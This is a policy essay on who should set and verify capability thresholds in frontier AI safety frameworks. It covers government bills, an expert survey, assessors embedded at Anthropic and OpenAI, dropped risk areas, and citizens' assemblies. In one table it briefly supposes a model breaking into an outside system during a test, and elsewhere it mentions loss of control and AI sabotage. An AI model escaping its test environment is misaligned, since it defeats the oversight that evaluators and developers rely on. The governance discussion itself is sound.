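The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a threshold set by government. Under the act, CAISI could require a company to specify limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to keep to them. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which Anthropic's policy allows under certain conditions.

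China also leaves specific capability thresholds largely to others. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. The framework covers weapons misuse and loss of control, and suggests grading risks by how people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed Chinese framework, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that a developer should not accept. Chinese regulators have power over releases, because companies must pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, but these assessments have mainly concerned the chatbots' output.

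### Would governments do better?

Governments may not have the expertise. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators would need considerable skill to check companies' risk estimates, and might have to make their own. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, but the government would first have to find people who could do the work, and AI developers would also like to hire many of them. MONITOR and FRONTIER avoid part of this problem by relying on independent organisations.

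Legislatures are also slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, about as long as Anthropic took to get from its first ASL-3 safeguards to its threshold for automated research. The bill would partly address this delay by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

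Developers may also write the rules that governments adopt. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026. A spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version of that act already required risk-management frameworks and independent audits. Legislators need advice from companies that understand the technology,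 but a weak law could be worse than a voluntary framework if it prevented states from passing stronger laws.

National rivalry gives governments their own conflict of interest. A government that wants its companies to lead may prefer a lax threshold, just as a company does. A lax threshold in one country also exposes people in other countries to danger, because a model's users and victims may be anywhere. Countries can safely disagree about the acceptable risk from a road tunnel, by contrast, because an accident there mostly harms people nearby.

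These objections don't apply equally to all four powers. Even a slow legislature can set the acceptable risk, because it need not change with every new model. Deciding how much danger people should have to live with also takes no special knowledge of AI. Capability thresholds, however, need frequent revision by people who understand the models. It would therefore be sensible for governments to set the acceptable risk in public and enforce the response when a model reaches a threshold. Developers would propose the capability thresholds and justify them against the acceptable risk, and people independent of both would judge whether a model had reached a threshold.

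Koessler and colleagues describe a similar division, in which regulators define acceptable risk and companies find ways to meet it. They warn that, until risk estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. A government could start with a rough standard and require a company to explain any decision that seemed to exceed it.

### What experts said in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked specialists who should set thresholds. Researchers at GovAI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI (the AI policy arm of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to OECD.AI's network of experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. About a fifth of the respondents who gave their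 sector worked in private companies.

Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should both set them | −0.03 |
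| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how they are set | 1.54 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | 1.56 |

The experts clearly rejected the arrangement that most developers have now. They were neutral about sharing the task between governments and companies. The survey's example of sharing, in which governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds, resembles the division suggested above. The experts preferred panels that included academics, civil society and the people affected, as well as governments and companies. They gave less support to input from the general public (0.66) than from any other group they were asked about.

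Employees of private companies were roughly neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other participants mildly favoured it (0.70). They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a threshold (0.50, compared with 1.33).

The survey can't settle who should hold each of the four powers, because it treated "setting" a threshold as a single task. An expert might want a panel to choose the acceptable level of risk and engineers to translate it into tests. Schuett and colleagues also note that they never directly asked whether thresholds were desirable, and that the wording of their statements may have implied they were. The experts responded before any developer had announced that it had reached a threshold or couldn't rule out having reached one. Still, agreement on outside verification was strong, and two developers have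 since taken steps towards it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can judge a model properly only if they can see the evidence. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements to place assessors inside their companies.

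| | Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | OpenAI, announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently |
| Limits | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

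Having an assessor work inside a company is much better than having the company send documents to a reviewer, because the assessor can follow up an odd result, compare what different teams say and notice what is missing from a report. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports also fills one of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in every framework. However, Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

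The right to redact may matter more than the lack of a veto, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version of METR's November study. A regulator with a right to see the full version could check such evidence without revealing it to competitors.

METR's presence in both companies lets its staff apply the same standards to each, but it also makes much depend on the judgement of one organisation. METR appears to have the money for a larger role, having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. It has reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. An organisation that knows several developers' secrets is still an attractive target, and developers could cite this as a reason to limit its access.

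Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The working conditions are similar, but bank examiners represent a regulator that can order changes and punish a bank for refusing. METR works at Anthropic because the company invited it. The SAFE AI Act would be closer to bank supervision, because the evaluators would work for the government and the Commerce Secretary could act on what they found.

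The auditors that companies must hire under the White House accord may be weaker than either. A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as companies sometimes have in finance, and the accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors but not for their results. Accreditation, which the experts in the 2024 survey supported, would help by letting someone other than the company decide which auditors are qualified.

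Five days after METR published its study, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, so the arrangement has not yet been tested by a serious disagreement between them. If METR had concluded that a model was past a threshold and Anthropic had disagreed, Anthropic's decision would have stood. METR could have published its objection, except for anything Anthropic redacted.

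## What would public deliberation add?

Before an assessor inside a company can judge whether a model has reached a threshold, someone has to decide which dangers deserve one. Developers usually present that decision as technical. Many STS scholars would call it a choice among futures, because a society that prepares for engineered pandemics but not for mass unemployment has prioritized one danger over the other. If only experts take part in the decision, they set these priorities on behalf of everyone else.

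### Why STS scholars want the public involved

In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the sheep farmers there. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions for more than twenty years. The scientists had expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in clay, but the upland soils were peaty and the grass kept taking it up. The farmers knew a great deal about their land and how sheep grazed it, but the scientists made little use of that knowledge.

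Wynne also argued that experts often misread public concern. They assume that people who object to a technology have misunderstood its risks, when those people may be asking who controls it, why anyone needs it and what will happen if the experts are wrong. Participants in the SPICE workshops asked such questions about a balloon they considered safe.

In 2003, Sheila Jasanoff, who co-wrote *CRISPR Democracy*, proposed "technologies of humility", which are methods for examining what prediction leaves out. She contrasted them with risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which can look precise while ignoring whatever is hard to measure. She suggested four subjects to examine, and the questions in the table apply them to AI.

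| Subject | A question for a frontier safety framework |
|---|---|
| Framing | Is the main danger a terrorist with a model, or a race between companies that makes every model riskier? |
| Vulnerability | Who would be least able to protect themselves or recover? |
| Distribution | Who profits from a release, and who bears the harm if it goes wrong? |
| Learning | When a model breaks into an outside system during a test, was the test badly isolated or is the list of dangers wrong? |

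Andy Stirling, who re-examined Collingridge's work, distinguishes between "closing down" and "opening up" a decision. Advisers close down a decision when they give a single recommendation, and open it up when they show how the best option changes with different assumptions and values. Public involvement doesn't guarantee openness, since organisers can close down a citizens' jury by asking it a narrow question. Developers who set a capability threshold have to close the discussion at some point, because testers need a definite line. Stirling's argument implies that developers should first show which other lines they could reasonably draw.

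People's ideas about the future also influence which thresholds seem reasonable. Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions have adopted. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), compare three texts about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments halt or strictly control its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance unless regulators get in the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such visions narrow the policies people consider. They chose only one text for each position, so the comparison illustrates their claim but provides limited evidence for it.

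Frontier safety frameworks reflect both a fear of catastrophe and an expectation that companies will keep building more capable models. In these frameworks, refusing to proceed mostly means pausing until safeguards are ready. This may be the right policy, but test results cannot establish that.

The Cumbrian case applies only partly to AI. The farmers knew things about their soil that the scientists didn't, but few people know anything useful about how a novice would make a biological weapon. The argument for involving the public in a bioweapons threshold therefore has to rest mainly on values. For everyday uses, the argument is stronger on both knowledge and values, because teachers, nurses and people who confide in chatbots may notice harms that a testing team would miss.

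### What the thresholds cover and what developers have removed

Nine of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded covered two to four areas of risk. The four usual areas were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. Most developers did not explain why they had left an area out, and none committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk not already on its list.

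Cohere, unlike most, gave a reason for its exclusions. It left out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves, saying that research on them was immature. That is a sensible reason not to write a detailed threshold, but companies should still look for these dangers, since a new danger will usually have little research behind it. Meta, by contrast, included large-scale fraud and scams, which Karnofsky thought might not justify a threshold because banks could adapt.

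Developers have also removed areas they once covered.

| Risk area | Developer and date | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI moved it out of the framework | Other policies would deal with it |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI made them a research category, with no threshold | They did not yet meet its criteria |
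| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic removed them from its policy | None |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other policies that cover persuasion, including limits on using the company's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

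In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation, which was OpenAI's rule that a harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of trust in elections would meet that rule only if a country could not recover from it. Whether a country could recover is partly a political question, and AI researchers have no special authority to answer it.

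Anthropic may also have had a good reason for removing nuclear risks from its list. A would-be nuclear attacker still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which no AI model can supply. GovAI suggests that Anthropic no longer thought these risks were likely to lead to catastrophe, but that is a guess, because the company didn't explain the removal. In the same revision, Anthropic added a category for sabotage by AI systems.

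Some widely shared concerns, such as AI's effect on work, have never had a capability threshold. A model can take over many jobs without gaining any single ability that a tester could call dangerous, and the effect depends on how employers use it. A developer's test for automated research measures whether AI can replace the developer's own researchers, but the response to a positive result concerns security and loss of control, not what happens to the people replaced.

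Another is concentrated power. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined a "highly capable" model partly through research that could quickly upset the global balance of power, but that concerns power between countries. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) is more concerned with a small group of companies and investors that controls chips, data centres, models and their funding. It calls the debate about AI safety a "decoy", because people who argue over how a model behaves may ignore who owns it. A company could become too powerful even if its models passed every dangerous-capability evaluation.

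The frameworks also assume that developers should build such systems. They set conditions for building the next model, so someone who thinks nobody should build it cannot express that view by proposing a threshold.

### The case for a narrow list

Developers can reply that they kept the list of thresholds short on purpose. People who disagree on most other issues agree that nobody should help terrorists start a pandemic, so a commitment limited to catastrophes can win support that a broader one would lose. A threshold for inequality would first require agreement on how much inequality is too much. Testers also need something they can measure, and a company with fifty thresholds would probably treat few of them as urgent.

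Other rules can deal with the risks that capability thresholds leave out. Governments already have employment, competition and election law, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks don't mention it. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for waiting too long to track some risks, but conceded that it is reasonable to leave out harms that people can fix after they start.

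This is a good argument against giving every concern a threshold. But someone still has to decide which concerns get thresholds and which are left to other rules, and those rules have to exist and work. A developer that drops persuasion from its thresholds because its usage policies cover it has moved the problem from a published commitment with a promised response to a policy it can change more easily.

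Developers also risk choosing the wrong kind of safeguard. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises "if-then" thinking for starting with a hazard in the model and then looking for the harm it might cause, when good governance would start with the harm. It compares this to blaming Hurricane Katrina's death toll on a broken levee. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Chatbot developers, for example, built filters against forbidden answers, but some users had very long conversations in which the model's safety training became less effective, and some of them came to harm.

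The criticism is weaker for biological weapons, because limiting access to a dangerous model could block an important route to the harm. It is much stronger for harms that depend on how people live with a technology, and the public is well placed to describe those harms.

### What happened when organisers asked the public

Attempts to widen the discussion of AI risk have often reached only professionals. The workshops behind *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, for example, brought together people from universities, industry, civil society and government. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly says that experts wrote the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of commitments from 2017, without much public input.

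Opinion polls reach more people than deliberative exercises do, but *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes that they give only a broad indication of how the public would judge a proposal. Deliberative exercises give participants information and time to discuss it. In a citizens' assembly, organisers usually invite a random sample of the population and then hold a lottery among those who accept, though people who accept may still differ from those who ignore the invitation. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), research on such assemblies finds that they deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily swayed by how elites frame an issue.

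**Ranking risks for OpenAI.** *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) describes an exercise with 1,000 Americans who matched the national population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, they said what mattered most to them in making AI safe for the public, and repeatedly chose between pairs of answers. The organisers told them the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Participants did not hear evidence or debate with one another, so most of the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation. Six volunteers later discussed the results with OpenAI.

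The organisers wanted to find out which risks needed new tests, but participants cared more about who would oversee AI than about any particular risk. Of 136 answers, the most popular was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. The second was a call for sufficient regulation, and the least popular was a call to scrap regulation. The organisers had written 92 of the answers, but participants contributed all of the top five, an example of what Stirling means by opening up.

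The ranking only partly supports the critics of frontier safety frameworks. Misuse, which included weapons, scams and misinformation, came first among the specific types of risk. Fears that advanced AI might take over ranked above concerns about jobs and inequality. On this evidence, a public list of dangers would overlap considerably with the developers' list, but add overreliance and put more weight on misinformation.

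The organisers removed answers they could not act on, giving the example of a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They had a practical reason, since OpenAI could hardly build a test for that. But this meant that an objection to the whole enterprise never reached the participants. The organisers of Asilomar had left out that kind of objection in much the same way.

OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and pointed to work it was already doing. But its revised framework of April 2025 had no threshold for overreliance.

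In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026) reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore, a political theorist who advised a similar OpenAI programme, concludes that companies already have proof that public input works but lack the will to use it.

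The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence was closer to a citizens' assembly. Forty randomly selected residents were paid to meet online over eight days, according to George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI*. They heard from experts and discussed how to assess risks, who should be accountable and what harm AI might cause in government administration, health, search and face recognition. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the assembly as a research team's attempt to find out what would happen if the public had a say. No developer or regulator ran it, so it had no obvious decision to change.

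Members of the public at a Stanford forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, reached a clearer judgement about acceptable risk. Stanford FSI reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussion they became open to riskier uses if developers provided safeguards for privacy or user control, which is in effect a simple if-then commitment.

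None of these exercises seems to have changed a capability threshold, and none asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. They are fairly good evidence that people can discuss AI sensibly, but much weaker evidence that companies will act on what people decide. Organisers sometimes claim a more diffuse influence. Connected by Data (2024), which hosted a discussion with members of Britain's People's Panel on AI, said the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions, which may be true but is almost impossible to check.

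### Speed, secrecy and expertise

A 2025 report edited by Maynard for the ASU Future of Being Human initiative casts doubt on whether responsible innovation can keep up with AI. It tests this against the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems improve themselves, companies guard their discoveries and governments race for advantage. The report compares public engagement under those conditions to fitting "a careful, consensus-based steering wheel to a rocket already in flight", because engagement assumes that people have time to think and are willing to share what they know.

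The worry about speed has since become more serious, because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A citizens' assembly on whether Claude Mythos Preview was safe to release would have reached its answer too late to be useful. But people do not need to deliberate about each model. They can decide in advance how large a risk of a pandemic they will accept, because that does not change every three months.

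Landemore proposes public deliberation at three speeds. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft set of principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online. National assemblies would follow, leading to a global assembly whose conclusions could replace the earlier results. If time ran out, the quick version would be better than nothing.

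The quick version has a serious weakness: the companies that need limits would run the consultation on their own platforms. Landemore acknowledges that the companies' models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that found 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. When a model summarises public opinion, its own bias could skew the summary.

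Secrecy mainly hinders judgments about particular models. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, warns that the details needed to diagnose a technical incident could be dangerous to share. To decide how much risk to accept, members of an assembly would need to know roughly how many people might die, how uncertain that estimate was, and what they would give up by delaying a model, but not how to make a pathogen. A company could still distort the assembly's decision by withholding information about benefits, drawbacks or past failures, so an independent party would have to check what the company provided.

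The expertise objection also depends on what the public is asked to do. The Cambridge board showed that residents with four months and the power to ask for documents could choose sensibly among experts' proposals, though they could not have designed the containment rules from nothing. A working group chaired by Stilgoe, described on Responsible AI UK's *Meet the Team* page, accepts that deliberation about AI is challenging but points to work on earlier technologies as evidence that it can be done.

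People may find remote dangers harder to discuss than a nearby laboratory. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* describes "existential fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to distant but terrible risks because they have more pressing worries. Paying participants and giving them several days would help them, but it would do little for everyone else, who may see no reason to accept the result.

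The ASU report calls responsible innovation "insufficient alone" but does not reject it. It recommends international limits on computing power and an agency to monitor large training runs, and still calls for more public involvement. Deliberation cannot force a company to stop, but a regulator with that power needs some basis for deciding when to use it, which deliberation could help provide.

### When consultation lends approval

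Stirling distinguishes three reasons for involving the public. People may have a right to a say, they may improve the decision, or the organisers may want them to accept it. Critics worry that companies involve the public mainly for the third reason.

Vertesi and colleagues argue that participation can make a future look inevitable. Participants help reduce a system's bias or make it more polite, while investors and executives still decide what to build, where the money goes and who owns the results. Anyone who takes part appears to have agreed that the system should exist. The exclusion of the statement against "dabbling" in AI gives this argument some support.

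However, the argument can be hard to satisfy. If critics treat participation that changes a product as another way of promoting the product, they leave people who want better rules with little to do. It would be more useful to judge an exercise by whether its organisers:

- named the decision it could affect, before it began;
- let participants change the question, including by asking whether anyone should build the system;
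- gave the results to someone with the power to act;
- required that person to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it.

OpenAI's exercise met the first condition only loosely, by focusing on new tests, and did not meet the second. OpenAI could act on the results but had promised only a general response.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on temporary groups of citizens and should study lasting democratic publics instead. A randomly selected citizens' assembly breaks up after it reports, whereas a trade union or campaign group can keep pressing a company for years. Assemblies can supplement that pressure, but they would weaken the public's influence if a government used them to avoid dealing with organised opponents.

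### One way to divide the work

A citizens' assembly could decide what the thresholds should cover and how much risk is acceptable. Experts could translate those decisions into tests, and a public body could verify the results. Suppose a government convened 100 randomly selected people for four months. They would start with a long list of possible harms, add their own, and decide how to deal with each. They might choose a capability threshold for AI help with biological weapons, and stronger election rules to deal with AI persuasion.

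A trigger for job losses could be based on events in the world instead of a model's abilities. For example, if employment in an occupation fell by 10% in a year and employers had clearly replaced people with AI, developers would pay into a retraining fund. As with other if-then commitments, the response would usefully be agreed before the harm occurs, but nobody would have to find the dangerous ability in a test.

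The members would then say how much risk they could accept. The table uses invented votes and the earlier invented example of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Attackers in that example have a 10% chance of completing each stage without the model. The last column shows how many people a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Added yearly risk | Members who would accept it | Safeguards due when the chance per stage reaches | People needed in each group |
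|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11% | About 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 14% | About 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 22% | About 140 |

If the assembly required two-thirds support, it would choose 1 in 1,000. If it required 90% support, it would choose 1 in 10,000, and the experts would have to report that nobody could run a trial with 40,000 novices. The members could then relax the limit, or keep it and require safeguards without waiting for a test. The members, not the experts, should make this choice, because it means either accepting more danger or paying for protection that may be unnecessary. The assembly should also publish the full range of views, since a legislature might reasonably give more weight to the 30 people who wanted the strictest limit.

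Developers and outside specialists would turn the chosen limit into tests and publish their reasoning. The public body would decide whether a model had reached the threshold, and the regulator would enforce the response. To make that decision, the public body would need a legal right to all the evidence, including what a company redacts from its published reports. Xiyue suggests that an assembly could also set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials could act quickly without deciding the extent of their own authority. The assembly might, for example, let a regulator hold back a model for 60 days but require a public justification for any extension.

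The assembly would meet again every two years, or after a serious incident that no threshold covered, to review how the institutions had acted. A standing body could do this more easily than a new assembly each time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that Britain create a standing body.

A government could use its contracts to give the assembly's choices some force even before it had a regulator. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that randomly selected citizens choose a small set of constitutions for AI models, and that companies adopt one of them to qualify for federal contracts. A government could also require contractors to meet the assembly's limits on acceptable risk, though companies that didn't want the contracts could ignore those limits.

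National assemblies would also disagree, and people in one country would still be exposed to models that another had approved. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, therefore want a global assembly, independent of developers and governments, to help set the pace of AI development. They argue that evaluators who work for AI companies and judge models against the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. An independent assembly might be more credible, but it would depend on governments and companies to carry out its decisions. If its members concluded that nobody should build a certain kind of system, the United States and China would both have to agree.
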